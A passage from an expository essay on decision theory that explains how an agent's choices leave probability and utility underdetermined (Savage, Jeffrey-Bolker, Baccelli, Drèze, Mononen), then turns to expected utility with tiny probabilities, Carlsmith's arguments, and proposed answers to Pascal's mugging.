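The q's cancel, so every option keeps its expected utility. The new probabilities can be any numbers that add up to 1, as long as q is above zero wherever p is. The new utilities are state-dependent, meaning the same prize has different utilities in different branches.

By Savage's theorem, there is exactly one probability function for an agent that satisfies his axioms, but the theorem considers only utility functions that give a prize the same utility in every branch. Two of the axioms, P3 and P4, are supposed to justify this restriction. Roughly, P3 requires that replacing a prize with a better one improves an act, and P4 requires that the event an agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize. But the rewritten utilities describe the same preferences, so they satisfy both axioms too.

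In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli (2021) points out that we could even give all of Savage's agents the same probabilities, such as equal ones for every branch, and attribute all the differences in their behaviour to their utilities. Choices don't show which branches an agent has ruled out, either. An agent that is certain a branch isn't actual behaves like one that thinks it possible but doesn't care what happens there. Armstrong's wire example relies on this equivalence.

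Choices reveal a good deal about utility. The recipe multiplies all the utilities in a branch by the same positive number, so it preserves their order and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. If a new roof is twice as great an improvement as a new door in a flood, it remains so. The recipe can change only how a gap in one branch compares with a gap in another. Baccelli therefore says that choices essentially identify what an agent wants but leave its beliefs essentially unidentified.

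The homeowner can ignore this when she decides what to do, but it matters to anyone who wants to change her mind. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, gives the example of a government that wants people to stop smoking. If smokers think only heavy smokers get cancer, the government should inform them of the risk. If they know the risk but find it hard to stop, nicotine patches will do more good. Many people also think a medical decision should combine the doctor's probabilities with the patient's utilities, but the patient's choices reveal only the products of the patient's own probabilities and utilities, not the utilities alone.

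### Dollars and yen

In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane describe an agent for whom two sets of probabilities seem equally natural. The agent faces three branches that differ in the exchange rate between dollars and yen. It is indifferent between receiving $1 in the first branch only, $1 in the second only, and $1 in the third only. Utility is proportional to money within each branch.

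| Branch | Yen per dollar | Probability if dollars have constant utility | Probability if yen have constant utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | .3333 | .4054 |
| 2 | 125 | .3333 | .3243 |
| 3 | 150 | .3333 | .2703 |

If a dollar has the same utility in every branch, the agent's indifference means that the branches are equally probable. But a dollar is 100 yen in the first branch, 125 in the second and 150 in the third, so the agent is also indifferent between those three sums of yen. If a yen has the same utility in every branch, then

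100q₁ = 125q₂ = 150q₃,

and since the three probabilities must add up to 1, they are .4054, .3243 and .2703. On this reading, the utility of a dollar varies. It is proportional to .822, 1.028 and 1.233, which are the ratios p/q from the recipe.

The agent's bets don't settle which reading is right. Suppose it makes all payments after learning the exchange rate. It would pay up to 33.3 cents for a bet that pays $1 in the first branch, and up to 40.5 yen for a bet that pays 100 yen in that branch, which is the same prize. Someone who took the price of the bet as the agent's degree of belief would get 33.3% in dollars and 40.5% in yen.

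Knowing how the agent plans to spend the money would help. If it buys its groceries in Osaka, and prices there don't depend on the exchange rate, the yen is probably the better standard. But we can't tell from its bets where it shops, and even the groceries might matter more to it in one branch than in another.

Economists use the same freedom in finance. Suppose that a recession has a probability of 1/5 and a boom has a probability of 4/5, and that an extra dollar gives investors twice as much utility in a recession as in a boom. A contract that pays $1 in a recession is worth 1/5 × 2 = 0.4 units of utility to them, and one that pays $1 in a boom is worth 4/5 × 1 = 0.8. Holding both contracts guarantees $1, so if we ignore interest, their prices sum to $1 and are about 33 and 67 cents.

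Traders call 1/3 and 2/3 the risk-neutral probabilities. An investor who believed them, and for whom every dollar had the same utility, would pay these prices. Traders can use them to price more complicated contracts on the same events without finding out how likely a recession is. But an economist who took 1/3 as a forecast would overestimate the risk of a recession, because the number is partly due to a dollar being worth more to investors during a recession. The economist can correct the mistake by looking at how often recessions have happened, whereas a single agent's choices don't come with a separate record of its beliefs.

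### The Jeffrey-Bolker transformation

In Savage's theory, an agent has preferences between acts but not between branches. Jeffrey's agents also have preferences about which branch is actual, because every proposition has a desirability. Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker found in the 1960s that even these preferences usually do not fix the probabilities.

The reason is easiest to see if we represent each event by a pair of numbers, (P, Q), where P is the event's probability and Q is P times its desirability, V. If A and B can't both happen, the probability of "A or B" is P(A) + P(B). By Jeffrey's averaging formula, multiplying this by the desirability of "A or B" gives P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B), which is Q(A) + Q(B). So the pair for "A or B" is the sum of the pairs for A and B. On a graph with P on the horizontal axis and Q on the vertical axis, each event is an arrow from the origin whose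 slope is its desirability. Combining two exclusive events means adding their arrows, and the agent prefers events with greater slopes.

The agent's preferences depend only on the order of the slopes, so we can redraw the graph in any way that preserves this order. The Jeffrey-Bolker transformation does this by mixing the two coordinates, so that part of what counted as utility now counts as probability.

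A traveller must choose between a left path and a right path. In Left World, the left path leads to a rich and charitable city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The traveller thinks the two worlds are equally probable and, before deciding, gives each path a probability of one half in either world. The table shows the result of subtracting half of Q from P and leaving Q unchanged.

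| Event | P | V | Q | New P | New V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path in Left World (city) | .25 | 1 | .25 | .125 | 2 |
| Right path in Left World (bandits) | .25 | −1 | −.25 | .375 | −.67 |
| Left path in Right World (swamp) | .25 | −.5 | −.125 | .3125 | −.4 |
| Right path in Right World (village) | .25 | .5 | .125 | .1875 | .67 |
| Left path in either world | .5 | .25 | .125 | .4375 | .29 |
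| Right path in either world | .5 | −.25 | −.125 | .5625 | −.22 |

The new probabilities of the four separate events still add up to 1, and the traveller still prefers the left path, but the traveller's beliefs are very different. Originally, the choice of path was no evidence about which world was actual. Now, taking the left path raises the probability of Right World, where that path leads to a swamp, from 50% to 71%. The traveller takes it anyway because the city is now worth 2 units instead of 1.

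The ranking survives because the new desirability is V/(1 − V/2), which increases with V as long as V is below 2. The new probability is P × (1 − V/2), which is positive under the same condition. If some event had a desirability of 3, its new probability would be negative, and we would have to mix in a smaller share of Q. In general, the new pair can be

P′ = dP + cQ, Q′ = aQ + bP,

for any constants with ad − bc > 0 that make P′ positive for every possible event. We can then scale P′ and Q′ so that the probabilities add up to 1.

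An agent's preferences do fix its probabilities if its desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. Any mixture that includes some Q would then make the new probability of some event negative, which the positivity condition rules out. If there is a limit on either side, some mixtures are allowed.

In some cases, probability and value can exchange roles. *Expected Utility Networks* (La Mura and Shoham, 2013) uses a scale on which all utilities are positive and the utility of the whole set of possibilities is 1. Q, the product of probability and utility V, then has all the properties of a probability, and V is the ratio of two probability measures, one for value and one for belief. We could use Q as the agent's probability and −1/V as its utility without changing the ranking.

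These transformations are nevertheless more limited than the recipe for Savage's agents. Two equally desirable events always keep the same relative probability. In the example, Left World and Right World both have a desirability of zero, so each keeps its probability of one half. The preferences of Jeffrey's agents between combinations of events also reveal something about their probabilities. Suppose an agent prefers a to b and b to c, but prefers "b or c" to "a or c". If the three events exclude each other, the agent can't think them equally probable, because "a or c" would then have the higher average. The natural explanation is that a is much less probable than b, so that "a or c" is mostly c.

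### Probability as a degree of caring

Some writers conclude that an agent's probability for a branch simply measures how much the agent cares about what happens there. Dai (2001) suggested this in *relevance of the real measure*, on a mailing list about theories in which every possible universe exists. Such theories usually give each universe a weight called its measure. Dai imagined two universes, A with measure 0.9 and B with measure 0.1. An experiment will have the result "a" in A and "b" in B, and an agent can bet $10 on "a" at even odds.

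The bet is worth 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8 when each universe is weighted by its measure, so the standard answer is to take it. But an agent that cared only about B would refuse, and Dai saw nothing irrational in that. He proposed dropping the idea of an objective measure and letting each agent's utility function determine how much each universe counts.

Hal Finney, another member of the list, objected that measure determines what people should expect to experience. Someone who cares only about an unlikely result, and bets accordingly, will usually lose. Dai replied that this is true if there is only one universe. If A and B both exist, this person loses in A but does very well in B, the universe they care about. Someone who bets on "a" does well in A and badly in B. Finney answered that people are more likely to find themselves in A, and suggested thinking of A as a simulation that someone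 runs nine times as often as B. Dai said that the extra runs would make no difference to the lives of the people inside, and that they didn't show why anyone should care about A nine times as much.

Dai's defence depends on both universes being real. If only one is real, the person who bets on B will probably lose $10, with no gain in another universe to offset the loss.

Dai's later post *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) compares the caring view with three others. Probabilities might be beliefs about which world is the real one, beliefs about which of many real worlds one is in, or degrees to which the worlds are real. Each view needs probabilities that an agent could have before observing anything, and any choice of these seems arbitrary. Dai leans towards the caring view, where arbitrariness is less of a problem because people may care about whatever they like. This view also suits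 updateless agents, which keep giving weight to branches that they know aren't actual.

One commenter asked why, in that case, anyone should care about worlds where things go wrong, since it would be more pleasant to care only about worlds where everything turns out well. Dai replied that people do care about the other worlds, and that they keep doing so for the same reason they don't decide to value everything infinitely. This is a fair answer for people who already care about ordinary worlds, but it gives no reason to think that someone who cared only about the pleasant ones would be making a mistake.

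Someone can care about a branch without wanting it to be actual. In *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*, Scott Garrabrant considers a coin with a 90% chance of landing heads. On the caring view, he cares nine times as much about what happens if it lands heads as about what happens if it lands tails. He needn't hope for heads, but he would rather receive a dollar if the coin lands heads than if it lands tails. In the terms used here, his caring multiplies the stake in a branch.

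Garrabrant also explains how a belief can be mistaken on this view. Someone who has no reason to suspect the coin may give heads a probability of 50%, because they care more about worlds with simple laws and infer that this coin will behave as coins usually do. That inference can be wrong, just as someone can be wrong about how to get what they want. But caring about simple worlds can't be wrong if it doesn't rest on anything else. Garrabrant still treats uncertainty about mathematics as ordinary uncertainty, because there is no world in which a false calculation is true.

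Vladimir Nesov, who devised the counterfactual mugging, reaches a related conclusion from the Jeffrey-Bolker transformation. He regards probability and utility as two parts of a description of an agent's preferences, neither more objective than the other. The agent's probabilities still have to fit the preferences it already has. But the algebra alone doesn't support his view. It shows that different pairs of probabilities and utilities lead to the same preferences, which would be true even if one pair described the agent's actual beliefs and desires.

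A commenter on Garrabrant's post raised a different problem. A student thinks she has a 60% chance of passing a test if she doesn't study and an 80% chance if she does. She should study because it makes passing more likely, and it is hard to see how studying could change how much she cares about anything. A defender of the view could adopt Lewis's branches, which specify how results depend on acts. The student might then give 60% of her concern to worlds where she passes whether or not she studies, 20% to worlds where she fails either way, and 20% to worlds where she passes only if she studies. Studying changes what happens in the last group but not how much she cares about each group.

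### Ways to separate belief from utility

The simplest way to recover a unique probability is to assume, as Savage did, that each prize has the same utility in every branch. This is reasonable for a small bet on a coin toss, since how the coin lands rarely changes what money can buy, but much less reasonable when the branches include illness, war or the loss of a home.

Frank Ramsey, who sketched such a theory in the 1920s, started from an event that the agent doesn't care about in itself. Some of his followers look for an event E such that, for any prizes x and y, the agent doesn't mind whether it gets x if E happens and y if it doesn't, or the other way round. They give E a probability of 1/2. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows that this doesn't solve the problem. We can explain the same indifference by giving E a probability of 1/3 and multiplying all utilities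 by 3/2 if E happens and by 3/4 if it doesn't. Choosing 1/2 already assumes that each prize is equally good whether or not E happens.

The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler allow evidence from hypothetical choices. They consider lotteries with stated probabilities, in which each prize specifies both an outcome and a branch. For example, the investor who pays 33 cents for a dollar in a recession and 67 cents for a dollar in a boom could be asked to imagine that a fair coin will decide which of the two happens. If she is then indifferent between an extra $1 in the recession and an extra $2 in the boom, a dollar has twice as much utility for her in a recession. Her prices are in the ratio 1 to 2, and dividing by the utilities gives probabilities in the ratio 1 to 4, so she thinks the chance of a recession is 1/5. The method is only as reliable as her answers, which have no real consequences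 for her because the coin toss is imaginary.

Another method uses real choices, but requires the agent to have some influence over the branches. Suppose a climber thinks that the probability of an injury is 1/2 if she climbs alone and 1/4 if she hires a guide. To rewrite her beliefs, we would multiply the probability of injury by some number x and the probability of no injury by y, and divide the utilities by the same numbers. The new probabilities must add up to 1 whether or not she hires the guide, so

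x/2 + y/2 = 1 and x/4 + 3y/4 = 1.

The only solution is x = y = 1, which changes nothing. Baccelli proves a general version, which requires the agent's acts to produce at least as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are branches. Sets are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The result also requires that the utility of a prize in a given branch not depend on the act. For example, the climber must not mind an injury more when she has paid for a guide.

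The economist Jacques Drèze, who first developed this approach in the 1950s, later combined it with the use of new information. In an example from 2018, a sailor plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores. There may be no storm, a storm that does minor damage, or one that breaks the mast. Taking on a volunteer crew makes a broken mast less likely if there is a storm, so the sailor's choices about the crew can be used to compare the utilities in the two storm branches. Waiting for tomorrow's forecast changes his probability of a storm, which allows those utilities to be compared with the utility in the branch without a storm. Both methods are needed to separate the sailor's probabilities from his utilities.

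The forecast helps only because the weather office supplies the probabilities of the different reports. Learning from evidence doesn't require separate probabilities and utilities. In *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, Wakker and Zank (1999) drop P4 and derive a theory without given probabilities, in which agents can still update on new information. An agent that learns that certain branches aren't actual can delete their terms from the sum and leave the other branches' products unchanged.

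Drèze admits that the conditions for fully separating probability from utility will often not hold. They can't be met through actions alone if the agent has no influence over the branches.

Philosophers who think that beliefs are real psychological states can hold that an agent has a particular probability and utility even if its choices fix only their product. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that an agent's beliefs exist independently of its preferences and help to cause them. On this view, the homeowner and her neighbour are in different states of mind, even if they always choose alike. An observer could distinguish them by checking what evidence each has seen, or by telling both how rarely the river floods and seeing who changes plans.

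A realist still has to accept some rewriting as a mere change of notation. Multiplying every probability by 10 is like measuring a length in different units. Replacing each probability p by 10ᵖ, and multiplying the new numbers where we would have added the old ones, also preserves the information. The paper's test is whether a fixed rule translates each number in one description into a number in the other, with one rule for beliefs and another for utilities. The state-dependent recipe fails this test because it turns the homeowner's single utility for a given prize into one number if there is a flood and another if there isn't, which no fixed rule can do. The rewritten version therefore describes a different mind. The test doesn't determine which of the two minds an agent has, so an observer still needs evidence besides the agent's choices.

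Recent results show that choices can separate beliefs from utilities if the agent doesn't maximise expected utility. Mononen considers a person buying health insurance who has no idea how likely an injury is and judges each policy by its lowest expected utility across all injury probabilities from 0 to 1. The worst case is always the branch with the lower utility, so she buys insurance until both branches have the same utility. If she stops when she would have $80,000 after an injury and $50,000 without one, the two outcomes have equal utility for her. Multiplying the utilities in one branch would change how much insurance she buys, and no change in her probabilities could cancel that effect.

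An expected-utility maximiser's purchases don't reveal how likely it thinks an injury is, because they could reflect either a high probability of injury or a great need for money after one. Mononen calls this a "knife-edge case" that arises because expected utility is a simple weighted sum. He proves that if an agent instead judges options by a range of probabilities, its choices fully identify its beliefs, provided it is uncertain about the relative likelihood of every pair of branches that matter to it.

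Baccelli reached a similar result by noticing that such agents use different probabilities for different options. The person buying insurance treats an injury as certain when she considers a policy that would leave her worse off injured than healthy, and as impossible when she considers one that would leave her worse off healthy than injured. Her probabilities vary with her options, as the climber's do, although she has no influence over whether she gets injured.

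Both results concern agents with a range of probabilities, which may not represent belief alone. A person may use the worst case because she knows very little or because she is cautious, and Baccelli warns that ranges inferred from choices probably reflect both. Neither result solves the original problem for expected-utility maximisers, because their preferences have the linear form that allows probability and utility to trade off.

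## The view that every probability counts in full

In expected utility theory, an agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, whether that probability is one half or one in a quadrillion. Many people would rather make an exception for very small probabilities. Defenders of the theory reply that such exceptions lead to inconsistent choices or rest on a misunderstanding of what utility is.

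### Weights from consistent choices

Suppose an agent doesn't set out to multiply anything, but avoids any policy if an alternative is better in some branch and worse in none. Economists call the remaining policies Pareto optimal. An agent that follows one of them behaves as if it had given each branch a fixed weight and chosen the policy with the highest weighted sum.

The homeowner's seal saves her 3,000 units in a flood and costs her 2 otherwise, so it is worth fitting if the flood's weight is above 1 in 1,501. Suppose she can also buy sandbags, which save 1,000 units in a flood and cost 1 otherwise, so they are worth buying only if the weight is above 1 in 1,001. If she buys the sandbags and refuses the seal, no single weight fits both decisions. She would have done better to toss a coin instead and fit the seal on heads. On average, that would have saved her 1,500 units in a flood, 500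 more than the sandbags, and cost her the same 1 unit otherwise.

The general argument has four steps.

1. Write each policy as a list of its conditional utilities, one for each branch. With two branches, every policy is a point on a graph.
2. If the agent can also choose between policies at random, every point on the line between two available points is available too. The available points therefore form a shape with no dents or holes.
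3. Any improvement on the chosen policy would lie above it, to its right, or both. None of those points is available, so a straight line through the chosen point separates them from the available ones. With more than two branches, a flat surface does the same job.
4. The equation of that line has the form w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ = k, where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities in the two branches, and no available policy gives a higher total than k. Neither w can be negative, because the improvements extend without limit in the direction of each branch. Dividing the w's by their sum turns them into weights that add up to 1.

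If the agent has a finite number of policies to mix, every Pareto optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of utilities across branches, with every weight above zero. Conversely, any policy that maximises such a sum is Pareto optimal, since an improvement in one branch with no loss elsewhere would raise the sum.

Wentworth's *Coherence of Distributed Decisions With Different Inputs Implies Conditioning* extends the result to an agent that makes many decisions on different information. The agent's response to an observation matters only in the branches where it would make that observation, so the best response maximises the weighted sum of utility over those branches, using the same weights as before. Dividing those weights by their total gives ordinary conditional probabilities. This assumes that a response to one observation changes nothing in the branches where the agent observes something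 else, which is false in the counterfactual mugging.

The derivation requires an agent to keep the same weights from one choice to the next, but it doesn't require those weights to match the agent's probabilities. Wentworth points out that if the lists contained amounts of different goods instead of utilities in different branches, the same algebra would give prices. A homeowner who is sure that the chance of a flood is 1 in 1,000, but acts as if it were 1 in a million, never chooses a policy that another one beats in this way. The same is true of an agent that gives no weight to very unlikely branches except to break ties.

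The argument also permits some very strange policies. If one branch contains a god who rewards people for filling their letterboxes with jam, then doing so is the best policy in that branch, and it is the best policy overall under some set of weights. The argument also takes the utilities as given, and it values a coin toss between two policies at the average of their utilities. It covers only a finite number of branches and policies, so there is always a highest utility, and it doesn't address whether utility could rise without limit.

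### Calling a utility huge

In the theory that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, it is contradictory to think that a prize has enormous utility but isn't worth pursuing at such long odds.

Their theory places four conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries with known probabilities. The agent can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences are transitive. Independence requires that if the agent prefers one lottery to another, it still does after each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a lottery between A and C is better than B if the chance of C is small enough, and worse than B if the chance of A is small enough.

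An agent that meets these conditions has a utility for every outcome, which the theory defines by the gambles the agent would accept. Set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. The utility of anything in between is the chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, that the agent would accept in exchange for it. That is how the holiday in Bangkok, described earlier, came to have a utility of 3/4 on a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Suppose the same traveller gives Dublin a utility of 1/4. A gamble with a 0.4 chance of Bangkok and a 0.6 chance of Dublin is then as good as a chance of Cardiff of

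0.4 × 3/4 + 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.45.

The gamble's expected utility is the chance of Cardiff that the traveller would swap for it. Multiplying by probabilities is therefore part of what the utilities mean, and it works the same way for a chance of 0.4 as for a chance of one in a million.

Suppose doing nothing has a utility of 0. If outcome A has a million times the utility of outcome B, the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of A. An agent that turns down a 1 in 100,000 chance of A to keep B therefore gives A less than 100,000 times the utility of B, whatever it claims. Carlsmith makes the same point about a coin toss in *On expected utility, part 2*. Someone who chooses Y if the coin lands heads over X for certain has decided that Y is at least twice as valuable as X.

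But people who call a prize huge may mean something other than its utility, such as the number of lives it would save. By that measure, saving a billion people is a billion times as good as saving one, but it might have only a thousand times the utility. The theory allows utility to rise as slowly as the agent's preferences require, and even to stop rising. If there is some probability p at which the agent would not give up B for any prize, however large, then no prize has more than 1/p times the utility of B.

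The argument also doesn't apply to anyone who rejects one of the four conditions. Continuity, for example, implies that some risk of death is small enough to accept for a slightly better dinner. People who walk a few streets to a better restaurant seem to agree, but if someone sincerely disagrees, no utility function of this kind represents their preferences, so they can't be misdescribing one.

### Small probabilities as larger conditional ones

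Carlsmith argues against the complaint that people who pursue small chances will predictably lose. Two replies add to the numbered-balls argument described earlier.

One of them builds a small probability out of larger ones. Carlsmith would rather save five lives if a coin lands heads than save one for certain, and would rather save fifteen if a coin lands heads than save five for certain. Neither choice feels reckless, but someone who makes both should also prefer a 25% chance of saving fifteen people, on two heads in a row, to saving one for certain. If the first coin lands heads, they would rather toss again for fifteen lives than save five for certain.

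People who reject the second toss in advance but want it after a first head can lose money for nothing. Suppose they hold a ticket that saves fifteen people if both tosses land heads. Before the first toss, they pay a dollar to exchange it for a ticket that saves five people if the first toss lands heads. If it does, they pay another dollar to change back.

Suppose an agent is always indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and saving twice as many if a fair coin lands heads. Repeating this step seven times shows that the agent is also indifferent between saving one person for certain and having a 1 in 128 chance, or about 0.8%, of saving 128. The medicine has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people. Both numbers are higher, so the agent should prefer the medicine to saving one person. The same conclusion follows if the agent demands 2.6 times as many lives at each toss, since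 2.6⁷ is about 800, which is still less than 1,000.

The other reply is based on what the people in danger would want. A thousand people are drowning, and a rescuer can either save one of them, chosen at random, or take a 1% chance of saving them all. The first option gives each person a 0.1% chance of survival and the second gives each a 1% chance, so all of them want the rescuer to take the second. If the rescuer knew whom the first option would save, that person would prefer the first. Carlsmith doubts that this should matter, because if it did, everyone would have a reason to pay the rescuer not to find out.

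Losing is still just as bad on this view. Someone who takes a long shot should still try to improve the odds, and can't excuse a failure by saying that it was always likely. One reader of the essay suggested that saving one life for certain appeals to people because they imagine an emergency. There, a rescuer who is 99.9% sure of saving someone must have very good evidence, while an estimate of 1% could easily be wrong. The reader found it much easier to choose the medicine after imagining a case in which the 1% was beyond doubt.

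People take very small probabilities seriously in some areas. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the example of civil engineering, where disasters such as building collapses may occur about once per million structure-years or less often, because designers and builders work hard to prevent them. Pilots practise for emergencies they will probably never face, and most people admire them for it.

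The coin-toss argument can reach any probability, however small, but it needs a better prize at each step. Carlsmith accepts that an agent whose utility has a limit will eventually reach an outcome so good that nothing is twice as good, and will refuse the next toss. Expected utility theory leads to fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than a tiny enough chance of something good enough, only if utility has no limit. Carlsmith regards this result as a red flag and a reason to be interested in utilities that have a limit. The drowning example doesn't settle the matter either, because the people in it agree only if the risk is spread evenly among them and they all already exist.

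### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying probability by utility is hardest to defend in Pascal's mugging, which is named after Pascal's wager. In the wager, the infinite reward of heaven makes believing in God worthwhile at any probability above zero. The mugging involves only finite quantities, so, as EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* notes, it doesn't depend on any paradox of infinity.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back double its contents the next day. Pascal refuses, and the mugger raises the offer to ten times the contents. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will keep that promise, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal now thinks the chance is much lower, because he doubts that the man has the 20,000 livres this would require. So far, his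 doubts have grown enough with the offers that none is worth accepting.

The mugger then claims to have magical powers and to come from the Seventh Dimension. He asks Pascal how likely it is that he has these powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶, a probability that doesn't depend on the size of the promise.

The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, which Bostrom counts as 1 unit of utility. A promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would be a fair exchange. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which is worth

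10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100

units in expectation, for a gain of about 99 after subtracting the wallet. Pascal can find no mistake in the calculation and hands the wallet over. Bostrom stipulates that his utility is proportional to happy days and has no limit, so he can't reply that a quadrillion days would be nearly as good as a thousand quadrillion.

Pascal's mistake may have been to name a probability before he heard the promise. An agent that waits can lower its probability as the promise grows, but the probability must fall fast enough to offset that growth. In *Pascal's Mugging*, the post that named the problem, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that it doesn't under Solomonoff induction, a standard way of setting probabilities. Solomonoff induction is a formal version of Occam's razor that measures a hypothesis's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional binary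 digit in that program halves the hypothesis's prior probability, its probability before any evidence.

Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. In a notation devised by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, 3↑↑3 means 3 to the power of 3³, or 7,625,597,484,987. Adding an arrow gives 3↑↑↑3, a tower of threes with 7,625,597,484,987 layers. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people in a computer simulation unless he gets five dollars. Each extra arrow makes the description a few digits longer, which might divide the prior probability by ten or a hundred, but it multiplies the number of victims by a factor too large to write out. Yudkowsky imagines a probability with as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that probability makes almost no difference to its size.

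A person would laugh at this mugger, but Yudkowsky worried that an artificial agent that calculated probabilities this way would let the threat outweigh everything else it cared about.

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) describes a mugger who claims no magical powers. He observes that the Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years. With an average population of a billion, that allows for roughly ten quadrillion future people, each living about a century. Anything that lowers the chance of extinction by one part in ten quadrillion then saves one life in expectation. Balfour concludes that an expected-utility maximiser should devote even its most trivial decisions to the long-term future.

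### Promises on the other side

One way for Pascal to weigh every outcome's utility by its probability and still keep his wallet is to look more closely at what might happen if he refuses the mugger. Critics of Pascal's wager have long pointed out that there might be a god who rewards only atheists. Hiller and Hasan's *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue with a similar reply.

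Their Pascal first tries to lower his probability as the promised reward grows. He puts the chance of receiving x promised days at 1 in 10⁶ × (x + 1,000), so that no promise has an expected value of more than a millionth of a day. The mugger replies that 2ˣ colleagues are silently making the same promise, which makes the expected reward unlimited again, even after Pascal divides it by 1,000 quadrillion because he doubts that the colleagues are serious. He could choose a probability that falls faster, but his only reason would be to keep his wallet, and he would have to change the formula whenever the mugger thought of a new story. Refusing to assign a probability to the mugger's promises would be just as arbitrary, since he assigns probabilities to everything else.

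A stranger then comes out of the shadows and asks how likely it is that one of the mugger's friends will give Pascal the same number of days because he refused. Pascal sees no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his word. With Bostrom's numbers, his options are:

| Branch | Probability | Hand over the wallet | Keep the wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mugger keeps his promise | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10¹⁸ | 1 |
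| Someone rewards a refusal | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0 | 10¹⁸ + 1 |
| Neither | Nearly 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected utility | | 100 | 101 |

The two enormous stakes cancel out, so he keeps the wallet for the sake of the one happy day. The mugger had tried to trick him by drawing attention to the unlikely rewards on only one side.

Hiller and Hasan stress that this is different from ignoring small probabilities. A single car journey has a small chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the two don't cancel and the driver should count the difference. The mugger objects that any large risk divides into tiny ones, such as the risk that he knocks Pascal out at one particular quadrillionth of a second or at the next. But stepping away makes every one of those possibilities less likely, and no opposing possibility offsets that.

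The reply works only if the cancellation is nearly perfect. If a reward for refusing is slightly more than 1% less likely than a reward for paying, Pascal should hand over the wallet. If the promise is a million times larger and the probabilities stay the same, a difference of slightly more than one part in 100 million is enough. The mugger can therefore overcome almost any near-cancellation by promising more. Yudkowsky had already pointed out that unless the probabilities cancel exactly, the tiny differences between them will determine the choice.

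The mugger's promise is also an obvious source of such a difference, since nobody has promised to reward a refusal. Hiller and Hasan answer that the promise may be evidence that he lacks the powers he claims. A being with unlimited powers would have little use for a wallet, but an ordinary swindler would want one. Suppose that one such being in a million would make Pascal this offer, compared with one ordinary person in a thousand. The offer then makes it about a thousand times less likely that the man has the powers.

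That is a good reason to distrust him, but it makes the two sides unequal again, this time in favour of refusing. Pascal would be keeping his wallet because of an astronomical expected reward for keeping it, and some further consideration could make accepting the better choice. To avoid this, Pascal needs a reason to think the two sides are equal. Hiller and Hasan show only that he has no reason to favour either. They concede that he might have to accept the offer if the totals did differ. They say their reply to Balfour works only where the tiny risks to future people have a counterpart on the other side, as they believe at least some do.

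### Lower priors for larger numbers

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different answer, which, according to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, first appeared in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. If the lives of N people depend on one person's decision, very few of those people can be in the position of making such a decision for N others. Before looking at any evidence, an agent should therefore give itself a probability of only about 1/N of being in that position. With this penalty, the number of lives that the mugger's promise is worth in expectation is about

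N × 1/N = 1,

before counting any evidence or any other reason for doubt. Adding another arrow no longer improves the offer.

Unlike Pascal's improvised formulas, the penalty has a rationale apart from the mugging. But it doesn't cover Bostrom's version, in which Pascal alone would enjoy the happy days, unless it counts days or moments of experience instead of people. It also leaves each possible promise worth about one life, so an agent that considers infinitely many promises still gets no finite total. Yudkowsky therefore combines the penalty with another for complexity.

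His main objection is that an agent with such a low prior could never change its mind. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googolplex of people, which is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. When the agent refuses, the mugger tears open the sky, and everyone in the street sees it. The agent can now believe that he has remarkable powers, but still not that he will save a googolplex of people. Each binary digit of evidence can halve the odds against a hypothesis, so overcoming a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ takes about 332 digits, which a record of 332 coin tosses would provide. Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex takes more than 10¹⁰⁰ digits, and a century of eyesight, at a million digits a second, supplies only about 3 × 10¹⁵.

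The same agent would have to reject some discoveries in physics. If a simple theory fitted all the observations of dark energy, but implied that our descendants could use it to create a googolplex of people, the agent would conclude that the theory was false. If it were true, people alive today, who might prevent those descendants from existing, would have far too much influence.

Yudkowsky later noticed that such an agent can still act sensibly. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is telling the truth, the agent's probability rises from 1/N to 10⁹/N. With N lives at stake, that is a billion lives in expectation, so the agent pays the five dollars while remaining practically certain that the mugger is lying. Its decision now depends on the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the promise. Yudkowsky found this reasoning suspiciously clever. He thought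 that he would instead admit that the prior had been wrong and listen to the mugger. An agent with limited time to think may have to do that, but it is then no longer simply updating its original probabilities.

The penalty causes much less trouble with ordinary astronomical numbers. Yudkowsky very roughly estimates that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the prior probability of being one of the early humans on whom all of it depends is around 10⁻⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome that, and looking around any room on Earth provides far more. By the same reasoning, the penalty gives little protection against Balfour's mugger, because the penalty for ten quadrillion people takes only about 53 bits to overcome.

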